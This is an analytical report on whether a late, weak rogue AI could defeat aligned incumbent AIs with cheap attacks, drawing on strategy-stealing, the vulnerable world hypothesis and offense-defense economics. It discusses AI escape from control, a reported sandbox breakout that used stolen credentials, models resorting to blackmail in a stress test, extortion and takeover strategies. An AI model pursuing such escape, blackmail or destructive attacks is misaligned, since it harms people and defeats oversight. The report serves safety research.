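# Could a Weak Rogue AI Get Past Stronger Aligned AIs with Cheap Attacks?

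## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether many well-behaved AI systems could protect the world from one that is not. In one version of the question, the well-behaved systems arrive first, spread through the economy, and together with the people they serve come to hold nearly all the world's computing power, money and legal authority. A hostile AI then appears with very little. Could it still get past them by using attacks that take far more resources to stop than to carry out? The usual examples are engineered pathogens, software exploits and sabotage of infrastructure.

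The more exact term for "well-behaved" is "intent aligned", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as describing an AI that is trying to do what you want it to do. A misaligned AI is trying to do something else. The definition doesn't depend on ability, so a misaligned AI may be brilliant or mediocre, and an aligned one can still fail by mistake. From here on, the *incumbents* are the aligned AI systems already in place, with the people, institutions and infrastructure behind them. A *late rogue AI* is a misaligned AI outside human control that appears after the incumbents have established themselves and starts with few resources.

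### How an AI gets outside human control

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken free of its control and hacked another company, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the models got out of a sandbox (a sealed testing environment), reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

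Some researchers dislike the word "rogue" for this incident. Ortutay quotes Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, who thinks the agents did what they were trained to do and the sandbox had very lax security. If Misra is right, the incident is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a late rogue AI would have to hide, build up resources and strike later, and agents pursuing a task set by humans have no obvious reason to do that.

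According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AIs have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but full escape and infiltration by an AI working as an insider were still hypothetical in October 2026. A late rogue AI needs something like full escape, since it has to keep running where its developers cannot switch it off. People might also release it on purpose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether aligned AI could hold off a hostile one, notes that some owners may want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better.

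### Why a head start looks like protection

Wherever it came from, a rogue AI would face stronger AIs that were already established. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, opens with the idea that an AI powerful enough to steer the future would use that power to keep later AIs from gaining as much. The draft is about a single power-seeking system, so the idea applies imperfectly to many incumbents that answer to people, but they would have the same motive and most of the same means. More computing power would let them run more AI copies and put more of them to work on defense, and money would buy equipment and labor. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds the advantages of legal standing, such as open channels of communication, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

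The aligned AIs' lead also removes a common reason for expecting an AI to win. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than humans could still win if they outnumbered humans and had more resources. A late rogue AI has neither advantage, because the AIs that outnumber everyone else are aligned and oppose it.

The law puts the incumbent aligned AIs at a real disadvantage, because they act for people and organizations that must obey it. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes how the law would limit different kinds of defender. An AI run by a private security company might have few legal options outside its clients' own systems. One run by the police could act only after someone had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory. The incumbents could try to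 deprive a rogue AI of resources by filling every profitable niche in the economy first, but they could not lawfully fill criminal niches such as theft. A takeover attempt also might not need much of a presence in the economy.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated the hope behind the head start precisely. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, one might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up going to things humans like, on average across possible outcomes. This hope assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the far future, a group of humans of about the same size has a counterpart strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. The influence is flexible if they can decide later how to use it, which matters because they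 do not yet know what they want in the long run.

The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI has a good way of making money, an aligned AI can make money in the same way and put it in a different bank account. The assumption only requires that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone watches the rival and imitates it. Some strategies depend on cooperating with others who share one's values, and only a majority can steal those from its rivals.

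A commenter on Christiano's post asked how the world would reach a 99-to-1 split, since a failure to solve alignment would more likely leave unaligned AIs with most of the resources. The commenter then suggested that people might mostly solve alignment before someone builds an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice, which is the late rogue AI's situation.

The arithmetic behind the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, and they may depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric if it doesn't matter who takes which action, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players,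 for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, given the policy the remaining players follow.

If one of 100 players is the rogue, *k* is 100. The other 99 each choose an action independently, using the same probabilities as the rogue. All 100 players are then in the same position, so they expect equal shares. Since the shares add up to 1, the rogue expects 1% and the coalition 99%. If the rogue side has several players, the majority divides into groups of that size and the same reasoning applies. The groups do not have to coordinate with each other, which Taylor thought important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

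Taylor pointed out that the majority must know something about the other side's strategy to copy it, and that real ways of gaining resources depend on circumstances such as location, so it is not obvious what copying would amount to. A commenter added that nobody can improve the guarantee, because in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

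For a weak attacker, though, the most important limits are in the definitions. If the shares always add up to 1, players can take from one another but cannot destroy anything. If the game is symmetric, every move works equally well for everyone, and no player is easier to hurt than another. An AI that can destroy things breaks the first condition, and if it does not need air or food, it also breaks the second.

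### Three exceptions and a reply

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Christiano considered the most important to be a failure to align AI at all, but this report assumes the stronger AIs are aligned. Three of the others are directly relevant to cheap attacks.

One asymmetry is human fragility. Aligned AIs may well want to keep humans alive, so an AI that cares only about making paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, can gain an edge by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people live on. Christiano noted that machines might instead be more fragile than humans, since they rely on a great deal of complex infrastructure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, included the problem in a newer list of failures in the July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, suggesting that agents with good values may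 have frail biological humans to protect while their competitors do not.

Value-sensitive bargaining is the exception that looks most like extortion. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values, 1% hold another, and they negotiate over the future. The small group may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the large group cannot copy the threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this was but could imagine it being "a big deal".

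Reckless agents, which do not care whether the world survives, can also use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents must avoid. Christiano thought this a minor problem because causing extinction deliberately is much easier than causing it by accident, and he did not think the smaller number of people who would try was enough to offset that difference. This offers little reassurance here, because a late-arriving rogue AI bent on destruction would be trying to cause extinction. Christiano also said his judgment rested on a contingent fact about technology, which could change.

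Christiano replied to all of this at the end of the essay. A large coalition of humans does not have to copy anyone, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". Overall, he judged that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to the truth to act on, while watching for the ways it could fail.

This is a good reply wherever the majority can see and reach the minority. But Carlsmith found that preventing dangerous competitors from arising or growing would require intense foresight and control, which could lead to stagnation or outright totalitarianism. Wei Dai, in the comments on Christiano's post, doubted that the majority would use its strength well. An aligned AI that defers to its users' mistakes may do worse than one that plans freely for the long term, and people cannot steal a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

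### The bypass argument

According to the bypass argument, a majority of aligned AIs cannot stop a rogue minority when attacks require few enough resources. The argument is related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. The bypass argument has four premises.

1. A late rogue AI with few resources can mount some attack that costs far more to defend against.
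2. The incumbents will not close off every such attack in time.
3. The incumbents can neither deter the AI nor catch it between attempts.
4. One success is enough for the AI's aim.

If stopping an attack takes a thousand times the resources needed to mount it, and the incumbents really do have to spend that much, a 99 to 1 lead in resources is not enough. The name refers to the AI getting around the gap in resources without closing it. Premise 3 matters more than it may seem to, because an attack that usually fails is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, but much less dangerous if the first failure leads the incumbents to the attacker's servers.

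Whether premise 2 holds depends partly on when defenses are installed. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario of AI takeover, disputes that an AI could win a "clean victory" with a pathogen. It lists defenses then in development: better air filtering and ventilation, ultraviolet light that disinfects air, and passive tests that would tell people within hours that they were infected. Such defenses could defeat the bypass argument for pathogens, but only if they are in enough buildings before the attack, and technologies still in development have not yet been installed.

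Premise 4 closely resembles what *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "single domain theorem," which says that the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in even one domain where winning is sufficient for takeover. The essay otherwise favors defense in layers, each making up for the holes in the others, but layering would not help against such an attacker. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the difficulty lies in whether any such domain exists. The essay treats an extraordinarily deadly bioweapon as a plausible case.

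The sections below test the premises in turn. The argument fails if any one of them is false, but which one is false may depend on the kind of attack and the AI's goal.

### Four aims

A late rogue AI might aim at survival, extortion, destruction or control, and "enough" in premise 4 means something different for each.

An AI that aims only to keep running can still be dangerous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a gamble with poor odds to certain defeat. The chaos from an attack might also give it room to hide, but the attack would alert the incumbents that there is something to look for. An AI with no aim besides survival would probably do best not to attack anyone unless the incumbents are already closing in.

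An AI that uses extortion wants a concession, such as money, computing power or a promise to leave it alone. There is some evidence that models will try this on a small scale. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran a stress test on 16 models, some of them resorted to blackmail to complete a task. But that test was staged, and extorting a whole civilization would require a threat that the incumbents believe and some reason for them to think that giving in would end the matter.

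An AI that only wants to destroy has the least to do after its attack succeeds. It doesn't have to hold or run anything, and it may not need to outlast its victims. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for this goal, if the single success is big enough. How big it must be depends on what the AI wants to destroy. For example, a pathogen that killed a great many people would leave the incumbents' machines untouched.

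To gain lasting control, an AI would have to defeat the incumbents and then keep its own hardware powered and repaired. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* sketches how a hurried attempt might go. The AI attacks fragile systems, extorts what it can in the confusion, survives, and then gathers resources, perhaps by paying or blackmailing people to build robots for it. The cheap attack is only the first step, and every later step depends on factories, power stations and workers that the incumbents controlled at the start.

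## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the late rogue AI

The bypass argument shares its central idea with an older worry, that some invention might make mass destruction so easy that no ordinary society could prevent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Balls cannot be put back, so if the urn holds a black one and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

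Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If governments had banned nuclear physics, expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In the optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after losing a few cities, and enforced the ban with informants, raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build any more.

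### What the hypothesis says

Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
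2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are involved.
3. Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Civilizational devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, and as a share of population it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he was asking what would justify drastic surveillance or world government, and people might reasonably accept those to prevent something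 much less bad than the end of humanity.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, since a civilization could leave the default condition in time.

### Which type a late rogue AI falls under

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation |
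|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups who want destruction and now have the means |
| 2a | A safe first strike, in which the side that launches first survives nearly unharmed | A few powerful actors with strong incentives to attack |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | A great many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary gain |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody intends harm, and even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead |

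A late rogue AI that can carry out a devastating attack with few resources is a Type-1 vulnerability, because a weak actor gains great destructive power. The events that produce such an AI may be a different type of vulnerability. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) as Type-2a, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival.

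A technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Easy nukes are the first kind. One person could destroy a city but would still find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them to hundreds of cities without being caught. Civilization falls in this case because hundreds of people act separately. In the second kind, which Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", one success by one small team kills billions. A single rogue AI would have to find a technology of the second kind or do the work of hundreds of attackers itself.

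### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom expects some people to use any weapon that becomes easy enough, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for revenge or extortion. He argues that if each person has some small chance of wanting to use it, a large enough population will contain people who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people worldwide, would not be deterred by any threat, even certain capture.

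Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. Suppose one attacker could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about 3.9 orders of magnitude, with each tenfold step about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the new size and the old one. That is a factor of two, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the chance is 0.3 divided by 3.9, or about 8%.

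In Bostrom's terms, aligning AI systems shrinks the residual among AIs. If one rogue AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, aligning 99% of systems does not remove the danger, and the aligned majority has to actively defend against the rest. Bostrom allows an exception for the early years of a technology, when so few people can use it that screening them makes a difference. AI may be in a similar position while only a few developers can build the most capable systems.

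A rogue AI most resembles the residual when it wants destruction or has nothing to lose, for example because it expects its developers to delete it. An AI that seeks lasting control resembles the residual less because it has a future to protect. Threats might therefore deter it, though they would never deter a doomsday cult.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies a similar picture to AI in general. In its account, society enters a "state of vulnerability" once an advanced AI has, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or malfunction can then trigger it. On this view, incumbent AIs are a danger too, because they have far more access than a newcomer and would only need to be misaligned or malfunction.

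### Where the fit is loose

The statistical argument needs a large population with mixed motives, but a rogue AI may be alone, and it might not want to devastate anything. Copying would enlarge the population. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that whoever can make one such mind can scale it up to a million. But the copies would probably share their goals, so either nearly all of them would be dangerous or nearly none would. They could also coordinate, which Bostrom's scattered attackers do not need to do, although the incumbents could try to intercept their messages. Copies also need computing power, which a late rogue AI initially lacks.

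A patient AI could be more dangerous than the human residual. Bostrom expects the public to support extreme measures after "several spectacular warning shots". Impulsive human attackers would provide these warnings, but an AI that waited until it could strike decisively might not. However, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may not be able to wait.

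A person who releases a deadly pathogen risks dying of it, which is why Bostrom has to look for attackers among people willing to accept terrible costs. Because an AI can't catch the disease, one with ordinary aims might consider an attack that only a suicidal human would, unless it depends on human workers to keep its hardware running.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) warned that terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" may have unclear meanings for beings very unlike humans. Policing illustrates the problem. Bostrom worried that encryption would hide activity online, but thought that strong surveillance of the physical world would get around it, because the authorities could watch what people typed and what appeared on their screens. An AI needs neither a keyboard nor a screen, so such surveillance would catch it only when it used human helpers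 or acted in the physical world.

Bostrom's threshold also measures harm to civilization rather than whether an attacker defeats anyone, so even proving the hypothesis would not establish premise 4 for an AI that wants control.

### Doubts about the hypothesis itself

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, as many people in technology believe. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg had found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar on a theoretical index. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

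This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have been growing steadily deadlier. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently dangerous discovery. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of coated magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire and would have no reason to fear it. Once they understood the chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the sands. Nielsen had not done the detailed calculations, but a long safe record is still compatible with a danger that nobody yet knows how to trigger.

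The problem with this reply is that no safe record, however long, could count much against the hypothesis. Nielsen concedes that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He also describes a range of views between it and a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear. Sandberg's remark about support teams is the part of the evidence most relevant to a late rogue AI, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2018, because an AI that can copy itself could do much of a team's planning and research, though not the physical labor.

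Nielsen calls a takeover by a rogue superintelligence the most discussed instance of the hypothesis, but thinks this emphasis is a mistake because the main concern should be the power such systems confer, whoever holds it. On this view, the incumbent aligned AIs could make the world more vulnerable just by being useful, because their discoveries would reach people with bad intentions. The best reply, which Nielsen also gives, is that society has usually handled new dangers as they came, through controls on equipment, law enforcement and other institutions, and would now have superintelligent help. Nielsen doubts that institutions can adapt fast enough. That doubt is less compelling in a world where aligned AIs are already established than in the world of 2025, since those AIs would be speeding up the defenses as well as the discoveries.

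### Aligned incumbents as an exit

If the incumbents hold 99% of the world's resources, perhaps the world has already left the default condition. Bostrom allows that one superpower would be enough to leave that condition if it could impose a rescue plan on everyone else, and an actor with that much power would amount to a weak form of global government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

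But wealth divided among thousands of owners does not remove the vulnerability. The incumbents would have to act together, detect a forbidden project before it succeeded, and have the authority to stop it in every country. For a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, Bostrom argues that even a single state without such controls would be unacceptable. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic about achieving such protection by ordinary means. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Good AGIs may fail because attack is easier than defense, because people don't trust them with enough power, or because they lack resources. Abundant resources would remove only the last of these obstacles. Byrnes considers extreme measures such as forcibly preventing all AGIs, or relying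 on friendly ones that humans cannot correct.

Bostrom illustrates sufficient policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI systems. When these detect something suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can dispatch police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world output, and savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover the cost.

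The loss of liberty is much harder to accept. Bostrom admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. Building the system and leaving it on standby would still create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Waiting for a clear threat before building it may not work either, since construction would take years and the warning could be as short as hours or days. Hanson objected that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new harms. Bostrom's defense is that the paper only claims to give one reason for stronger governance and doesn't settle whether it would be good overall.

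Two proposals would reduce the loss of freedom from surveillance. Nielsen suggests "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are today. Most past systems served a regime and had little outside oversight, so Nielsen thinks there is plenty of room for better designs, but does not offer one. The other proposal is to monitor hardware more than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments track AI chips, prevent smuggling, and keep dangerous models away from rogue actors. This is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but it would miss an AI running on stolen computing time in a legitimate data center.

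Centralized surveillance has a further drawback when the enemy is an AI. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the software developer Vitalik Buterin argues that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them to attack. He would rather make potential victims harder to hurt.

### Herd's argument that the first to strike wins

All of this assumes that the incumbents stay on the same side. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), argues that they might not, even if every AI is aligned. The first AGIs will probably follow orders, because people who run AI projects like power and because such an AI is probably easier to build than one that shares humanity's values. Their owners could use them to stop anyone else from building AGI (a "pivotal act"), but if progress is fairly slow, this would require sabotage and intrusive monitoring, which might fail or start a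 nuclear war. If nobody dares, AGIs that can improve themselves will spread until someone orders one to hide, build self-replicating factories, design new weapons and attack.

Herd compares the result to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players. In that game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but when all betray, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The most ruthless owner has an advantage because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) supports one step of the argument. It argues that as AI that can assist AI research spreads, more actors become able to do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder.

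Herd's attacker is not a late rogue AI in the strict sense, because the AI obeys a malicious owner. If the attacker can secretly close the gap in resources, it also doesn't need a way around that gap. A commenter on the post objected that defenders can grow exponentially too, so their relative position need not change. Suppose the sides start at 99 to 1, and the attacker doubles its resources every month while the defenders double theirs every two months. The attacker catches up after about 13 months, but by then it would have had to grow almost 10,000-fold unnoticed. If both sides grew at the same rate, it never would catch up. Herd answered that the worst actors will be the first to grow without restraint, and that releasing a lot of energy is far easier than building something that withstands it.

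Another commenter saw a tension in the argument. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act was feasible, because winning means being able to stop all rivals. Herd replied that a pivotal act could be feasible but bloody, and that owners might put it off until the worst of them acted. The objection is stronger when aligned AIs arrive well before the attacker, since they had the first chance to act, with every advantage. A third commenter expected each owner's AI to warn that a race to strike first would end in disaster. The warning would help only if cooperation offers most owners something better, and Herd was not sure it does.

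After the discussion, Herd thought that a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. Herd also came to expect that the first groups to control AGI would attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, and hoped they would declare a moratorium and enforce it with minimal force. In Bostrom's terms, this would take the world out of the default condition, with the same danger that the enforcers never give up their power. Much of the disagreement in the thread depended on whether attack is easier than defense. One participant called this "a giant crux" and was astonished to know of no literature on it.

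## What it means for attack to be cheaper than defense

Most research on whether attack is easier than defense is about armies. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states feel more threatened by one another when attack is easier than defense, and scholars have disagreed ever since about how to measure this "offense-defense balance". *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) replied to critics who thought the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured. It defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which favors defense.

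The bypass argument is easier to follow if we invert this fraction. The *cost ratio* is the cost of defending against an attack divided by the cost of mounting it. A high cost ratio favors the attacker, and the invader above faces a ratio of one third. Whether the incumbents can defend themselves despite a high cost ratio depends on the *budget ratio*, which is what they can spend on defense divided by what the rogue AI can spend on attack.

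A cost ratio is only meaningful for a particular objective. Preventing a rogue AI from extorting money could cost a very different amount from preventing it from seizing control. The ratio also depends on how much protection the defender wants. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that older definitions treat success as all or nothing, which is a poor fit for attacks such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. They instead consider how much an attacker must spend to reach a fixed level of expected success. A defender may be able to halve an attack's chance of success at low cost even when it lacks the resources to make the attack impossible.

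### The price of September 11

People who call attacks cheap are often thinking of another number, the *damage ratio*, which is the harm an attack does divided by what it cost to mount. For example, the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost al Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille), written for the 9/11 Commission. *Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack on New York City* (Bram, Orr and Rapaport, 2002) puts the losses from the World Trade Center attack at $33 billion to $36 billion through June 2002. That estimate counts the lifetime earnings of the workers who died, wages lost in the city's disrupted industries, and the cost of cleaning up and rebuilding. Together, these figures give a damage ratio of between 66,000 and 90,000.

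Carter and Cox (2011), in *One 9/11 Tally*, put the figure far higher, at $3.3 trillion, or about $7 million for every dollar al Qaeda spent. Destroyed property, deaths, injuries and cleanup make up only about $55 billion of their total, and lost business and travel another $123 billion. Around $2.5 trillion is for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, other military spending and the care of veterans, including costs projected decades ahead. Another $470 billion is extra spending on homeland security and domestic intelligence, which is a cost of defense and shouldn't count as damage. Even estimates made soon after the attacks were hard to compare. GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed eight studies and found that they used different economic criteria and covered different periods.

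The cost of stopping the attack is separate from these figures. In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller considered only an exact repeat, in which terrorists hijack airliners and crash them into buildings. They estimated that hardened cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and air marshals about $900 million. Passengers who fight back cost nothing. Before September 11, crews had learned to comply with hijackers, because most hijackings ended in negotiation. The passengers on the fourth plane heard what had happened to the other planes and attacked the hijackers that same morning.

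If these yearly costs stay constant for ten years, they compare with the cost of the plot as follows.

| Defense | Cost over ten years | Cost per dollar al Qaeda spent on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who fight back | $0 | $0 |
| Hardened cockpit doors | $400 million | $800 to $1,000 |
| Air marshals | $9 billion | $18,000 to $22,500 |
| The whole Transportation Security Administration | over $60 billion | over $120,000 |

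The doors cost less than one eightieth of the New York losses. The figure in the last row, for airport screening, is higher than the damage ratio for New York, but screening also protects against bombs and other threats, so it would be unfair to attribute its full cost to this one plot. No single measure in the table removes all the risk. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the doors remove about a sixth of it.

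The damage ratio is still useful for deciding which defenses are worth buying. Stewart and Mueller supposed that without new security there would be one repeat every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year on average. If the doors remove a sixth of that risk, they save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. Air marshals fly on so few planes that they save only about five, at $180 million each. US regulators typically accept $1 million to $10 million per life saved. These are rough guesses, but the doors would pass that test even if they worked a tenth as well. So the incumbents might be able to afford a defense against a rogue AI and still reasonably decide not to buy it, because the attack looks too unlikely. Premise 2 of the bypass argument, that they won't close off every cheap attack in time, could be true for this reason.

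The attacker's costs are also less clear than they look. Al Qaeda raised about $30 million a year, and Roth and colleagues estimate that $20 million of it went to supporting the Taliban, who sheltered the group. The staff of the 9/11 Commission left the training camps out of the cost of the plot because the camps existed anyway. If we count a full year of al Qaeda's income as part of the plot's cost, ten years of cockpit doors cost only about 13 times as much as the attack. A late rogue AI would also have overheads, such as hiding its servers, doing research and paying for failed attempts. Estimates that count only the last step of an attack will therefore overstate the cost ratio, especially for an AI that can attack only once or twice.

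### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the outcome of a conflict can change a great deal if attacker and defender both double their spending. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so building the other half much more than doubles the wall's value. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

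Their model of software flaws shows the effect in numbers. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws that nobody has found, and each unit of effort finds one at random. An attacker who spends *A* finds *A* flaws. A defender who spends *D* finds and fixes *D* of them. The attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that still work. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker is left with 0.9 when each side spends 1, 2.5 when each spends 5, 0.9 again when each spends 9, and none when each spends 10. At low levels the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. At high levels the defender has found nearly everything.

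In the model, further effort by both sides always helps the attacker up to 5 units each and the defender after that, but who is ahead depends on what counts as success. If the attacker wants one working flaw on average, it needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender's 1, 2 against 5, and 10 against 9. The cost ratio, which is the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, is then about 0.9, 2.5 and 0.9, so in this case the advantage passes from the defender to the attacker and back. If the defender puts in more than 9 units, no amount of effort is enough for the attacker.

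Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for an invasion. In their example, the front has ten points, each army can fit at most one unit of troops at each point, and an attacker needs two soldiers for every defender to break through. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its troops. If each army has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with five each, none do.

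A late rogue AI could not match the incumbents' effort, but the flaw model also applies when effort is unequal. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and the incumbents always put in 100 times as much effort as the AI. If they put in 100 units and the AI puts in 1, the AI finds an average of 0.9 unfixed flaws. At 500 units against 5, the average rises to 2.5, and at 1,000 against 10, it falls to zero. A hundredfold lead does not protect the incumbents until they have fixed nearly every flaw, and after that the AI's effort doesn't matter. In practice, their greater resources help because they can go straight to the stage where no flaws remain, if there is one. The model favors the defender by assuming that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which favors the attacker because similar automated tools would probably find many of the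 same flaws.

The pattern holds only if the defender can fully cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles. Interceptors sometimes miss, and too many in the air would get in each other's way. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time and a ship fires one at each of ten incoming missiles, two missiles get past on average. If both sides fire a hundred, 20 get past. An arms race between equals therefore keeps getting worse for the defender. But if the ship can fire five interceptors at each missile, only about one missile in 3,000 gets past. So attack can have the advantage between equals while a defender with a large lead, like the incumbents, is still safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work.

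### One defense or ten

Suppose the incumbents can spend $1 trillion on defense and the rogue AI can spend $10 million on attack, a budget ratio of 100,000. Suppose also that each attack costs $1 million to mount and $100 billion to defend against, so the cost ratio is also 100,000. The AI can afford ten attacks. If each needs its own defense, the incumbents must spend their entire $1 trillion. If one defense stops all ten, they spend $100 billion, a tenth of their budget.

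If attacks become ten times cheaper, the AI can afford a hundred of them, and the ratio of defense cost to attack cost rises to a million. Defending against each attack separately would then cost the incumbents $10 trillion, far more than they can afford, while a single defense that covers every attack would still cost $100 billion. In general, if every attack needs its own defense, the incumbents can keep up only while the cost ratio is no higher than the ratio of their budget to the AI's. If one defense covers everything, all that matters is whether they can afford it. How many attacks each defense covers is therefore as important as the cost ratio.

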